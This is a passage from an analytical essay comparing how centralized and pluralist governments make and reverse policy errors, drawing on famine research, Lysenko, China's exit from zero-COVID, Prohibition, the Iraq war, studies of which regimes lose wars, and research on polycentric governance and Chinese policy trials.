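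Wealth and war also complicate the comparison, because democracies tend to be richer and more peaceful. In Plümper and Neumayer's estimates, each extra 100 dollars of income per person is associated with about 46 percent fewer famine deaths, and each step up a four-level scale of civil conflict with nearly five times as many. The link with democracy remains after adjusting for both, but Plümper and Neumayer estimated nine influences from 35 deadly famines, which is too few to separate them with much confidence.

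### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Comparing states within India avoids much of this problem, because the states share a national government and a constitution. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) studied 16 states from 1958 to 1992. They measured how much subsidized grain each state distributed when its harvest fell, and how much it spent on relief when floods destroyed crops.

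In their theory, some politicians always help, some never do, and opportunists help only if it wins votes. Voters cannot see directly how hard a politician is trying, so opportunists have little reason to act unless newspapers report what they do. The press here informs voters as well as the government. Its reports have less effect on a politician who cannot lose office, and voters cannot punish neglect they have not heard about.

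The results fit this theory. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1 percent more grain, and one at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3 percent more. Flood relief followed the same pattern. States also responded more strongly where turnout had been higher and where the main parties were more evenly matched. Differences in average income had no detectable effect.

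The circulation of newspapers in regional languages made a difference, but that of English and Hindi papers did not. This makes it less likely that states with many newspapers were simply better organized in other ways, because general education or social progress would probably have raised readership of all three. Regional papers are more likely to report a failed harvest nearby, and more of their readers depend on the state government for help. Besley and Burgess also predicted circulation from newspaper ownership, since readers tend to distrust papers run by political parties, and this method gave even larger effects.

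This study is the best evidence for Sen's mechanisms, although it measures grain and money, not lives saved. The extra grain was modest compared with the fall in harvests, so the study does not show that newspapers alone would have prevented a famine. Because every state held elections, it also cannot show how much a free press would achieve under a ruler whom nobody can remove.

### Deaths that do not make news

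The strongest evidence against a simple preference for pluralism comes from Sen himself, in work with the economist Jean Drèze. In the 1980s, about 12 of every thousand people in India died each year, compared with 7 in China. Drèze and Sen applied the difference to India's population of 781 million in 1986:

781 million × (12 − 7)/1,000 ≈ 3.9 million extra deaths a year

They compared this with an estimate of 29.5 million deaths in China's famine. At 3.9 million extra deaths a year, India would have exceeded that number every eight years. It would have passed even the highest estimate of the famine's toll, 45 million, in less than twelve years.

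China and India had similar life expectancy in the early 1950s, so China's later advantage developed largely after that. Its government built rural clinics, trained large numbers of health workers and distributed food widely. By the early 1980s, China had more than twice as many doctors per person as India, and they were spread more evenly across the country. China made most of these gains before its economy began to grow quickly. A central authority committed to basic health care could provide it without waiting for voters to demand it.

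Drèze and Sen's explanation is that starvation makes news in a way that ordinary malnutrition does not. Reporters can photograph a crowd at an empty grain store, and an opposition leader can demand that the government fill it by next week. A child who dies of diarrhea because she was underfed appears only in the statistics. A government forced by the press and elections to respond to a drought may still be free to keep neglecting its clinics.

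Pluralist governments can avoid this neglect. Sri Lanka, which also held competitive elections, expanded its medical services and introduced free or subsidized food in the 1940s. Its death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand in that decade and to 8.6 in the next. Within India, Kerala had the highest newspaper circulation of the 16 states and distributed the most public grain per person. India's excess deaths therefore show that competition for votes does not guarantee that a democracy will correct slow, widespread failures. China's record shows that a government can do well at a long-term task and still fail catastrophically in a crisis.

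### Famine in war

Most recent famines have had less to do with mistakes. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system for measuring hunger, recognizes a famine when at least a fifth of households face starvation, at least 30 percent of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people, or four in every 10,000 young children, die each day. The IPC has rarely found all three. WZID's *Famine spreads to two more areas in Sudan, global hunger authority says* lists cases in Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and more recently Sudan and northern Gaza.

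Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since 2023. By December 2024 there was famine in five areas, including Zamzam, the country's largest camp for displaced people, according to Al Jazeera's *Famine spreading in war-torn Sudan, UN-backed report says* (2024). In November 2025 IPC (2025) confirmed famine in El Fasher and in the besieged town of Kadugli. It estimated that conditions were similar in Dilling, another besieged town, but had too little data to classify them. WFP USA's *Famine Conditions Confirmed in Sudan’s El Fasher and Kadugli* reported that fighting had largely cut El Fasher and Kadugli off from traders and aid, while hunger had eased in areas where the fighting had died down.

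In May 2026, nearly 19.5 million Sudanese, two in every five, faced crisis levels of hunger, according to World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). IPC's *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026) reports that by October a severe drought had spread across more than half of the country and crops were failing. That month Britain and 31 partners urged the warring parties to lift their restrictions on aid, according to allAfrica's *Famine Risk Is Rising in Sudan As 19.5 Million Face Acute Hunger* (2026).

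Starving a besieged town into surrender is deliberate, so it is not a decision error, and better information would not prevent it. Fighting can also cause hunger unintentionally by destroying harvests and driving farmers from their land, and hunger surveys do not establish motives. But Sudan's famines provide little evidence about whether concentrated power leads to mistakes.

Gaza raises a different difficulty because Israel, which controlled the crossings through which food entered during its war with Hamas, has competitive elections and a relatively free press. Its government rejected the IPC's finding of famine in 2025. Gazans cannot vote in Israeli elections, so those elections gave them no direct protection, just as British elections gave none to people in Bengal. Plümper and Neumayer's account fits both cases better than a simple count of famines in democracies and autocracies, because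 it depends on whether the hungry have any influence over the government that controls their food.

Seventeen of the 22 African famines on the World Peace Foundation's list also occurred during conflicts, including Nigeria's, where the Islamist group Boko Haram destroyed food supplies and blocked aid. The other five all occurred under autocracies, as Sen would predict, but five cases are too few to establish much. Much of the statistical link between autocracy and famine may therefore reflect famines that rulers were willing to let happen. The evidence that rulers starve people by mistake comes mainly from individual cases, of which China's is by far the largest.

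## Why some failing policies are kept and others reversed

Mao read Peng Dehuai's criticism of the Great Leap in 1959 and pressed on, so telling a ruler that a policy has failed is not always enough to end it. A failing policy usually ends only when four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone says the policy has failed, and the people in charge hear it.
2. They have another policy to switch to.
3. Someone who wants to switch has the power to do so.
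4. Switching does not endanger that person's own position.

Fear and censorship can keep criticism from being heard. A government that jails the advocates of other approaches may have no alternative to switch to. Vetoes can leave no one able to act, because they obstruct repealing a bad law as much as passing one. A leader who has taken personal credit for a policy may lose authority by dropping it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Autocrats* treats this as a particular problem for strongmen, whose power depends partly on seeming to know everything. An elected leader who started a failing war is in a similar position.

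A failing policy can last for decades if just one of the four conditions for reversing it is rarely met. Suppose each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding in any given year, independently of the others. All four then hold in 41 percent of years, and a failing policy lasts about two and a half years on average. Centralized governance is more prone to silencing critics. If fear leaves criticism only a 5 percent chance of getting through, the average rises to 39 years, and giving the ruler complete power to switch policies would lower it only to 31. The average is also 39 years if critics speak freely but vetoes, a greater obstacle under pluralistic governance, leave only a 5 percent chance that anyone can act.

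### Lysenko and Soviet biology

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko promised the Soviet government bigger harvests. His best-known technique, vernalization, meant chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, report that plant scientists advised thorough testing in 1929, but the government ordered immediate use in 1931. By 1935 it was clear that the technique took too much labor and could do harm, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated.

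Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin as he began his policies of terror. The state shot 12 of the 52 members of the agricultural academy between 1936 and 1938. Police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

Even so, biologists went on teaching genetics and disputing Lysenko's ideas until 1948, and after the war they sent the party's Central Committee many complaints about him. They also had an alternative, since Vavilov had built a network of breeding stations and collected seeds from about 50 countries. But geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, while Lysenko promised one in two or three, and made new promises when earlier ones failed.

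No one could overrule Stalin, who shared Lysenko's belief that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. In 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin for help against the geneticists and reported on his work with a branching wheat. He promised a yield of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, compared with 700 to 800 for ordinary wheat, although he knew that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed. In August 1948 Lysenko denounced genetics at the academy's meeting in a speech Stalin had reviewed, and genetics research and teaching then stopped.

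Stalin's death in 1953 weakened Lysenko's influence but did not end it. About 300 scientists signed letters against him in 1955, and he lost the presidency of the academy the next year. But Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, also supported him, and Lysenko was president again in 1961. Genetics returned to schools and laboratories only after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, following disputes over biology and many other matters. By then, it had been clear for 29 years that vernalization had failed.

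Lysenko's damage to harvests is hard to separate from the damage done by collective farming. The famines of 1932–33 and 1946–47 killed about 6 million and 2 million people, but both came before the ban on genetics, and they helped Lysenko by making the government desperate for quick results. The damage to science is easier to document. At Vavilov's plant institute alone, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and twelve more spent many years in prison or exile. Soviet biology could recover partly because geneticists in other countries had kept working. Under a singleton, a ban on a science would apply everywhere, so there would be no foreign laboratories to relearn it from.

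### China's exit from zero-COVID

From January 2020, China tried to stamp out every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. For two years this met the government's aims well. Then the much more infectious Omicron variant made outbreaks very hard to contain. Australia had already given up the same policy in August 2021 and New Zealand in November. Taiwan followed in May 2022.

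According to *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023), China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the party's top committee in March 2022 that "perseverance is victory", amid growing calls to live with the virus. In May, halfway through a two-month lockdown of Shanghai, he ordered the party to fight all speech that questioned zero-COVID. A party congress in October was due to give him a third term, and Pei thinks the leadership kept the policy mainly to avoid losing control of the epidemic before then.

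The order affected preparations as well as speech. Pei argues that a local official who stocked up on fever medicine, added hospital beds or pushed harder to vaccinate the elderly would have seemed to doubt the policy, and therefore seemed disloyal. The government also refused to approve foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens, although the Chinese vaccines worked less well against Omicron.

Meanwhile the costs rose. The economy barely grew in the second quarter of 2022, and by December manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row. Pei puts the direct cost of enforcement that year at about 229 billion yuan, or 33 billion dollars, most of which fell on local governments whose income was already dropping.

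On November 10, less than three weeks after the congress ended, the leadership relaxed some rules. Protests against lockdowns broke out in many cities on November 26. Pei infers from indirect clues, such as a district committee's mention of an unannounced meeting, that Xi decided to end the policy on November 27. The government dropped almost all restrictions on December 7. Pei thinks the protests were too small to threaten the party and mainly turned a planned gradual exit into a sudden one.

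About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. The government reported about 81,000 deaths in hospitals by the end of January. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, reviewed the peer-reviewed studies of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. Four of these studies made large-scale estimates:

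| Main data | People covered | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Internet searches for mourning and funerals | Everyone | 713,000 |
| Obituaries from academic institutions | City dwellers | 917,000 |
| A survey about deaths in people's families | Everyone | 1.35 million |
| University obituaries and internet searches | People aged 30 and over | 1.87 million |

Fung and colleagues rate all four studies as having a high risk of bias because none had access to national death records. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the highest figure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.71 million to 4.43 million. The estimate is based on 203 deaths among current and retired employees of three universities in Beijing and Harbin, and uses searches for words such as "crematorium" to extend the increase in deaths to other provinces.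 *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of how the virus spread and estimates 1.41 million deaths. The true toll was therefore probably around a million or more, and far above the official count.

Not all of these deaths resulted from a decision error, because any exit would have exposed a population with little immunity. The policy had also kept deaths low while it lasted. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the study with the lowest estimate, found about 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal between January 2020 and November 2022. Subtracting the exit wave still leaves 767,000 lives saved. This comparison is with ordinary years, so it leaves out the deaths that an uncontrolled epidemic would have caused in 2020. The mistake was keeping the policy after Omicron emerged without preparing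 to end it. A modelling study published in May 2022 had already projected about 1.55 million deaths over six months and recommended how China could reopen safely in stages.

According to a thesis by Wang, Australia and New Zealand relaxed restrictions gradually and strengthened medical supplies as they did so, while China and Vietnam relaxed theirs abruptly without strengthening supplies. Four countries are limited evidence, but Vietnam is also a one-party state, and the contrast fits Pei's account of why Chinese officials did not prepare.

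### Iraq and Prohibition

Democracies can also hold on to failing policies despite strong criticism. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs that turned out not to be active. Congress had authorized the use of force the previous October, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Having two chambers vote is a weak safeguard against error when most of their members rely on the same intelligence reports. The press was free to check the government's claims, but in 2004 the New York Times admitted that its coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been.

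In October 2004 the US government's chief weapons inspector reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Voters re-elected Bush a month later. In November 2006, with Iraq in civil war, they gave the opposition Democrats control of Congress, and Bush responded by sending more than 20,000 extra troops. Barack Obama, who had opposed the invasion, won the presidency in 2008. Shortly afterwards, Bush's government signed an agreement with Iraq to withdraw all American forces by the end of 2011, and Obama carried it out. Elections helped to end the war, but it took three of them, and nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died by the time the forces left.

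Prohibition shows how vetoes can protect a bad policy. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the making and selling of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. People drank less, at least at first, but an illegal trade enriched criminals and corrupted the police. In January 1931 a federal commission described widespread evasion of the law, yet most of its members opposed repeal. Repeal required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 36 of the 48 states, so any 13 states could have kept the ban nationwide. The Depression increased the need for the lost alcohol taxes, and in 1932 the Democrats won a landslide on a platform that included repeal. Congress proposed a repeal amendment in February 1933, and the 36th state ratified it on December 5.

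| Policy | In force | A clear sign of failure | Delay after that sign | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysenko's methods | 1931–1964 | 1935 | 29 years | Party leaders removed Khrushchev |
| Zero-COVID | January 2020–December 2022 | March 2022 | 9 months | Xi reversed it under pressure |
| Iraq war | March 2003–December 2011 | October 2004 | 7 years | Elections and a withdrawal agreement |
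| Prohibition | January 1920–December 1933 | January 1931 | 3 years | An election, then a constitutional amendment |

The delays depend heavily on which sign of failure one counts from. Smuggling was common well before 1931, and counting from Australia's exit would lengthen China's delay to 16 months. But no reasonable choice of dates makes the democracies consistently faster. The quickest reversal and by far the slowest both happened under centralized governance, as one would expect if much depends on what one ruler happens to believe.

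### Which governments start wars and lose them

War allows a more systematic test, because researchers can compare how often different governments win the wars they start. Earlier studies summarized in *Rulers and Generals* found that democracies win more of their wars than autocracies, and win them faster and with smaller losses. Desch, a political scientist, finds other explanations, such as the balance of military power, more plausible than democracy itself.

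The political scientist Jessica Weeks classified autocracies by whether anyone can hold the leader to account and whether civilians or soldiers are in charge. In what she calls a machine, other civilians can remove a civilian leader, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. In a junta, other officers can remove a military leader. A boss is a civilian personalist ruler, whom no one can hold to account, and a strongman is the military equivalent.

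In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks found that civilian autocracies with powerful insiders, or "machines", were no more belligerent overall than democracies. She extended the analysis in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), which several specialists assess in Reiter, Downes and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016). In yearly data on pairs of countries since 1945, personalist rulers threatened or used force significantly more often than democracies or machines. In data on wars since the interwar years, machines won as often as democracies, while personalist regimes were significantly more likely to lose. Personalist leaders were also far more likely to stay in office after a defeat. Saddam Hussein, for example, lost Kuwait in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

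If a few insiders who can remove a leader are enough to prevent reckless wars, then that power matters more than elections do. The lost wars also may not have been decision errors. A ruler who expects to survive a defeat may be acting sensibly by his own aims when he accepts bad odds, because soldiers and taxpayers suffer most of the losses.

The data are thin in places. Juntas lost three of the eight wars they fought, but four of those eight were Japan's, and Weeks counts only one of the four as a defeat. One of the reviewers points out that it would be just as reasonable to count Japan's war in China and its border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan as defeats, which would bring the juntas' losses to five of eight. Treating Japan's four wars as a single lost war gives three of five. Either way, juntas would look about as bad as personalist rulers. Most machines were also communist, so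 ideology might explain some of their caution. Some errors also don't show up in records of wins and losses. American forces took Baghdad within three weeks, so the invasion of Iraq would be listed as a success.

A leader's responsibility for a policy also affects whether it is kept. Croco, in *Peace at What Price?*, finds that leaders who share responsibility for starting a war are much more likely to be punished at home for failing to win it than leaders who inherited it. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (2015) reports the same for civil wars, where responsible leaders were 65 to 96 percent more likely to be punished for doing badly. Such leaders therefore keep fighting rather than compromise, and their wars are more likely to end in major victory or total defeat.

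The threat of punishment can thus discourage a leader from starting a bad war and also from ending one. The effect depends on how harsh the punishment is. Hein Goemans, another of the book's reviewers, counted 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 10 percent of those who left by regular means were exiled or otherwise punished, while 76 percent of those removed by coups or other irregular means were exiled, imprisoned or killed. Goemans thinks fear of being removed this way helped push Argentina's ruling general, Leopoldo Galtieri, to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982. Elected leaders usually risk only their jobs, so it is safer for them to admit failure.

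Personalist rulers often face little risk of losing power while a war continues. Foreign Affairs' *Putin's Forever War* (2023) reports that since 1945 only 7 percent have lost power during a war between states that began under their rule, and argues that continuing the war in Ukraine therefore protects Vladimir Putin. MacKinnon (2023), in *An End to the War Doesn't Mean the End of Putin*, cites research by Croco and Weeks finding that personalist rulers since 1919 have mostly survived their wars, however badly they fought. If so, Putin could probably survive ending the war too, and the risk of a coup explains less of why he keeps fighting.

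Accountability can also hinder learning. *Learning Traps* (Sayed 2025) models voters who remove a leader whose policy visibly fails. A leader who is fairly sure what works will try a bold policy, but one who is unsure chooses a moderate policy whose results reveal little, just when a clear test would be most useful. A secure autocrat can test a bold policy but has less reason to act on a bad result.

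### Failures that never become famous

Historians write about Lysenko because his case was extreme. If two systems of government made equally many bad decisions, and one reversed 95 percent of them within a year while the other reversed 80 percent, each would still leave enough disasters to fill a book, and a reader of the book could not tell which system did better. A proper comparison would need a list of policies drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. Goemans makes a related complaint, that Weeks does not ask in the case studies what another kind of government would have done in the same circumstances.

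A different choice of cases could make democracies look terrible. Starting with Indiana in 1907, more than 30 American states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilization of people they considered hereditarily unfit. The laws, like Lysenkoism, rested on bad biology. They led to more than 60,000 sterilizations, and some remained in use into the 1970s, longer than Lysenkoism lasted. Geneticists could criticize the laws without risking prison, but the victims had little political influence.

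Interest groups can preserve a policy that almost everyone else would drop. The United States has propped up sugar prices for most of the period since 1934. Each grower gains a great deal, while each household loses only a few dollars a year and has little reason to organize against the policy. A ruler who doesn't need the growers' support could end it immediately, but one who depends on them would find it at least as hard to end as Congress does.

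### Whether an unchecked ruler can change course faster

Defenders of centralized governance can point out that a ruler who needs nobody's consent can drop a failing policy as soon as he is persuaded to. If Pei has the date right, Xi took ten days to end zero-COVID. Repealing Prohibition took more than nine months after Congress proposed it, even though an election had already settled the matter. China also changed its farm policy quickly after Deng Xiaoping became its dominant leader in 1978. Within about five years, nearly all farming households had moved from collective teams to working their own plots under contract.

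A centralized government can reverse a policy quickly once the ruler is persuaded, but persuading the ruler can take a long time. Xi abandoned zero-COVID in ten days, after nine months of defending it and forbidding others to question it. Collective farming in China lasted more than twenty years, through the worst famine on record, and ended only after Mao's death in 1976. Stalin was never persuaded to drop Lysenko.

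Reversing a policy quickly is harmful when nobody knows the change is coming. The Diplomat (2024) argues that the end of zero-COVID was far more traumatic than it would have been had the authorities planned for it and announced it well in advance. A slow public debate gives hospitals and families time to prepare. A ruler who can reverse a policy overnight can also bring it back, as Mao did when he revived the Leap after Lushan.

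Rulers may not adopt better policies after a crisis either. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) tested the common belief that financial crises open the way to economic reform. Crises had no significant effect on reform in democracies, but in non-democracies they could lead governments to undo earlier market reforms. Whether that was a mistake depends on the reforms, but the finding doesn't support the idea that governments with concentrated power respond to bad news by quickly improving their policies.

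In most of these cases, the policy ended only when power had passed, or was about to pass, to someone who had not staked a reputation on it. Xi is the exception, since he dropped his own policy while still in power. Franklin Roosevelt did not have to defend Prohibition, Obama had opposed the Iraq war, and Deng could blame the radicals around Mao. Elections bring in such leaders on a fixed schedule, whereas the Soviet Union and China had to wait for the ruler to die or for his colleagues to revolt. An autocracy with regular succession could get some of the same benefit without elections, but a single ruler with no fixed term and no rivals could continue a mistake for as long as he believed in it.

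## What many independent centers of decision do to errors

Replacing the leader is one way to end a bad policy, but it also helps if part of the world never adopted the policy. Lysenko's ideas also took hold in other communist countries, but Western geneticists kept working, and Soviet biologists could later learn from them.

Political scientists call an arrangement with several independent centers of decision "polycentric governance". Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren brought the term into the study of politics in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many towns, counties and agencies provided services side by side. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) quotes the original definition, which refers to "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other". These centers form a system only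 if they take one another into account, whether by competing, making contracts, cooperating or asking a central body to settle their conflicts.

*The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Lofthouse and Herzberg, 2023) explains that in a polycentric system, large units make some decisions and small units make others, depending on the size of the problem. Polycentric governance is therefore different from pushing every decision down to the lowest level. Lofthouse and Herzberg add that international politics is always polycentric because there is no world government. A singleton would end that, although a world federation could still have many centers below the top.

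Independent centers might limit the damage from errors in three ways:

- **Containment:** a mistake stays in the jurisdiction that made it.
- **Comparison:** results elsewhere show what went wrong.
- **Backup:** another center takes over when one fails. This is what a single point of failure lacks.

### What containment, comparison and backup need

Containment works only if the harm stays local. If one of ten equal provinces adopts a bad farming method and loses 20 percent of its harvest, the country loses 2 percent. If the province instead dams a river and loses nothing, but four provinces downstream each lose 20 percent, the country loses 8 percent. The province that built the dam has no reason to reconsider, because by its own aims it has not made an error.

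Comparison works only if someone measures the results and the places are similar enough. If a province's harvest falls by 12 percent in the year it adopts a new method, the weather may be the cause. But if harvests fall by only 9 percent in similar provinces that kept the old method, the new one probably accounts for about 3 percentage points of the drop. A government that imposed the method everywhere at once would see only the 12 percent drop.

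Schoenefeld (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Polycentric Governance Systems*, thinks policy lessons transfer best between places that share the conditions behind the original success, such as a similar political system. This is a middle position between scholars who think policies depend too heavily on their setting for lessons to transfer and those who expect a good policy to work anywhere. He also doubts that public bodies will study one another without outside pressure, since they rarely lose customers to a better-run neighbor.

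Centers can back each other up only if they do not share the same flaw. If each of three centers fails 10 percent of the time, and they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. But if 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a common cause, such as the same faulty software or the same bad advice, the chance that all three fail together rises to about 2 percent, or twenty times as high. Adding more centers cannot bring it below 2 percent. Similarly, adding decision-makers whose results are correlated does little to steady a country's growth.

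### Police departments, irrigation canals and forests

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career testing whether many centers of decision perform worse than one. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge America's many small police departments, expecting large ones to be more efficient. Ostrom and her colleagues compared small departments with large city departments that served similar neighborhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis. Other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. None of the studies found a case in which a large centralized department did better, judging by several indicators of performance.

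A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that police departments rarely duplicated one another's services. The most efficient departments also produced more with the same resources in areas that had many departments. But radio communications and crime laboratories worked more efficiently where only a few producers served the whole area. Patrol officers probably benefit from knowing a neighborhood, while a laboratory needs expensive equipment that a small town would seldom use. The best number of centers therefore depends on the task, even within one public service.

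Wai Fung Lam compared irrigation systems in Nepal run by farmers with those run by the government. After accounting for terrain and other natural conditions, he found that the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water to the fields at the far end of the canal, and produced more crops. Later work extended the data to 229 systems and confirmed the result. The farmers met regularly, wrote their own rules, appointed monitors and punished people who took too much. If they agreed on a bad schedule, their own fields went dry, and they could change it at the next meeting. Still, farmers may have built their own systems mainly in places where neighbors already trusted one another, which would exaggerate the advantage of self-government.

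An experiment in rural Colombia comes closer to isolating the effect of rules made by outsiders. Villagers played a game in which each decided how much time to spend harvesting from a shared forest. In five villages, players could talk to one another between rounds. In five others, the organizers limited everyone to the amount that was best for the group, and each player had a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. Players under this rule harvested more than those who could talk. A central authority can thus choose the right policy and still get a worse result if it cannot enforce it.

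Ostrom's work on forests favors neither side so clearly. Among 163 forests in several countries, government-owned, legally protected forests were no denser than the rest. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, forests were in better condition where the users monitored them more. Ostrom concluded that no general type of ownership was best, and that it mattered more whether the rules fitted the place and whether users thought them fair.

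These studies are good evidence that small centers can manage local services well, and that merging them does not reliably improve results. They are weaker evidence about containment or backup, because they measured everyday performance, not what happened after a serious mistake. The harms they cover, such as a dry field or a slow police response, are also visible, local and fairly easy to reverse.

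### What two reviews of the research found

Baldwin and colleagues searched for empirical, peer-reviewed articles on polycentric governance published between 2006 and 2020. They found 179 and analyzed the findings of 112 in depth. The table shows how many of these supported each claim.

| Claim about polycentric governance | Support among the 112 studies |
|---|---|
| Rules can fit local conditions | At least three studies |
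| Centers experiment and learn | Nearly a dozen, though at least five studies warn that this is not automatic |
| The system copes better with outside shocks | Several, often on condition that the centers coordinate well |
| People see decisions as legitimate | Several |
| Past adjustments build up a stock of solutions | None tested it directly |
| Coordination is costly | At least a dozen |
| Accountability is weak | At least eight |
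| Marginalized groups lose influence | At least seven |
| Powerful actors manipulate the system | At least four, while at least two suggest the opposite |
| Complexity or vetoes block change | Several |
| Conflicts become intractable | None |
| Harm spreads from one center to others | At least two |

The counts do not show how common each benefit or harm is, because researchers chose cases that interested them. Most studies were qualitative case studies, which rarely show how a centralized government would have handled the same problem. Most also covered two years or less, which is too short to observe a center making a mistake that unfolds slowly, its neighbors noticing, and all of them changing course. The research has therefore hardly tested the most important claim about learning.

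One of the few longer studies, by Barnett and Anderies, compared two lobster fisheries. In Maine, fishers could change the rules in response to changes in their catch. In Nova Scotia, where results had less influence on the rules, the governance system declined. Baldwin and colleagues report that systems with dispersed authority adapted poorly to ecological change when their centers had no effective way to coordinate or exchange information.

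*Polycentric Climate Governance* (Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema, 2024) reviews 28 studies of efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions across cities, countries and cross-border networks. None of the studies examined the global scale, where the climate problem ultimately lies. Local projects did best when a national government set targets, provided money and punished rule-breakers. Where governments stayed out, companies could make environmental promises with little substance.

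The two reviews largely agree, but they share an author and draw on some of the same studies, so the second adds less confirmation than it seems to. Both suggest that independent centers work best within a larger framework that somebody maintains. This fits the 1961 definition, which left room for a central body to settle conflicts, and weakens any argument that breaking up authority is enough to reduce error.

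### How systems with many centers fail

**Harm that crosses borders.** When one country taxes carbon emissions, factories may move to a country that doesn't, taking jobs and pollution with them. Schoenefeld notes that this "carbon leakage" can lead governments to compete in weakening their rules. It can also push them to find cheaper ways to cut emissions and to persuade their neighbors to act. No country can contain the harm from its emissions, because all countries share the same atmosphere. Lofthouse and Herzberg argue that failures in a polycentric system affect only part of it, but they accept that competition can become a race to the bottom if the rules reward it. Their argument that failures stay contained is theoretical, and it holds best for institutional failures, such as a badly run energy agency.

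**Blame-shifting.** When several bodies share a task, each can leave the work to the others and blame them if it goes badly. In the Bihar drought, for example, the national and state governments both delayed, although the same party ran them. Voters can remove a government that errs only if they can tell which one it was. Adding centers therefore weakens accountability unless the law clearly assigns each one's responsibilities.

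**Slow coordination.** Some problems need all the centers to act together, and each additional party that has to agree can hold up the rest. Baldwin and colleagues call this a "joint decision-making trap". But several centers can also get around a stalemate. According to research by Gillard and colleagues that both reviews cite, local and private actors in Britain might keep climate policy moving when the national government stalls. This helps when each center can do something useful alone, but not when the problem requires all of them to act, as when one country leaves a dangerous epidemic unchecked.

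**Capture.** A company that cannot dictate policy to a national government may be able to dictate it to a small town that depends on its jobs. Local bodies may lack the expertise to challenge it. Larger systems are vulnerable too. Kellner and colleagues report that powerful actors at Australia's Great Barrier Reef avoided carrying out the relevant laws, while industry, politicians and parts of the media presented the rules as an obstacle to economic development. Capturing one of many centers does less damage than capturing the only one, but it may be much easier.

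Centers benefit from comparison by copying what succeeds, but copying makes them more alike. Suppose one of ten provinces adopts a policy that looks excellent at first but does serious harm in its fifth year. If the number of adopters doubles each year, eight provinces have the policy by the fourth year and all ten by the fifth. When the harm first appears, no province without the policy is left to serve as a comparison or a backup. American sterilization laws spread from state to state in a similar way, although each state was free to decide for itself.

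Formally independent centers can also take direction from the same sources. The headquarters of transnational climate initiatives are concentrated in North America and Europe, and C40, a network of large cities, relies on foundations and international organizations that limit its members' freedom to devise their own strategies. Centers that depend on the same funders or advisers make fewer separate judgments than their number suggests. Slower copying between centers would preserve some of their differences but also delay the spread of policies that work.

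### Policy trials run by one center

A central government can try to learn from comparison without giving up control by testing a policy in a few places before extending it nationwide. In principle, it could do this better than a federation, because it could choose trial sites at random, require reluctant regions to take part, measure results the same way everywhere and stop a trial that went badly. Independent states decide for themselves whether to try a policy, so those that do may be unrepresentative. Each state also has a reason to wait while others take the risk.

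China has run such trials on a larger scale than almost any other country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 trials that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. Typically, a ministry announced a trial and selected provinces, and the provincial governments picked the cities or counties. About 46 percent of the trials did not lead to a national policy, so the government was willing to drop ideas. The records include only trials that the central government had endorsed, so they leave out many local ideas that failed earlier.

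The government's planning commission wanted trial sites that represented the country. Wang and Yang tested whether they did by comparing income per person in each trial's sites with that in places left out. In 80.7 percent of trials, the chosen sites were richer. The bias was greater for policies whose national adoption was still in doubt, which the government most needed to learn about.

Officials' careers help explain the choice of sites. Taking part in a trial raised a local politician's probability of promotion by about 22 percent if the trial succeeded, but not if it failed. Cities whose leaders had better prospects of promotion joined more trials. When a former official of a province became a minister, the ministry assigned that province about 29 percent more trials. Ministries also avoided places with recent unrest. Altogether, conflicting incentives within the government accounted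 for nearly half of the bias toward richer sites.

Local leaders then worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. During a trial, participating counties spent about 5 percent more on the policy area involved, such as farming or infrastructure. Wang and Yang found this by comparing spending across policy areas within each county, over time, and between counties. When a policy later went nationwide, counties that had not taken part in the trial did not increase their spending in the same way.

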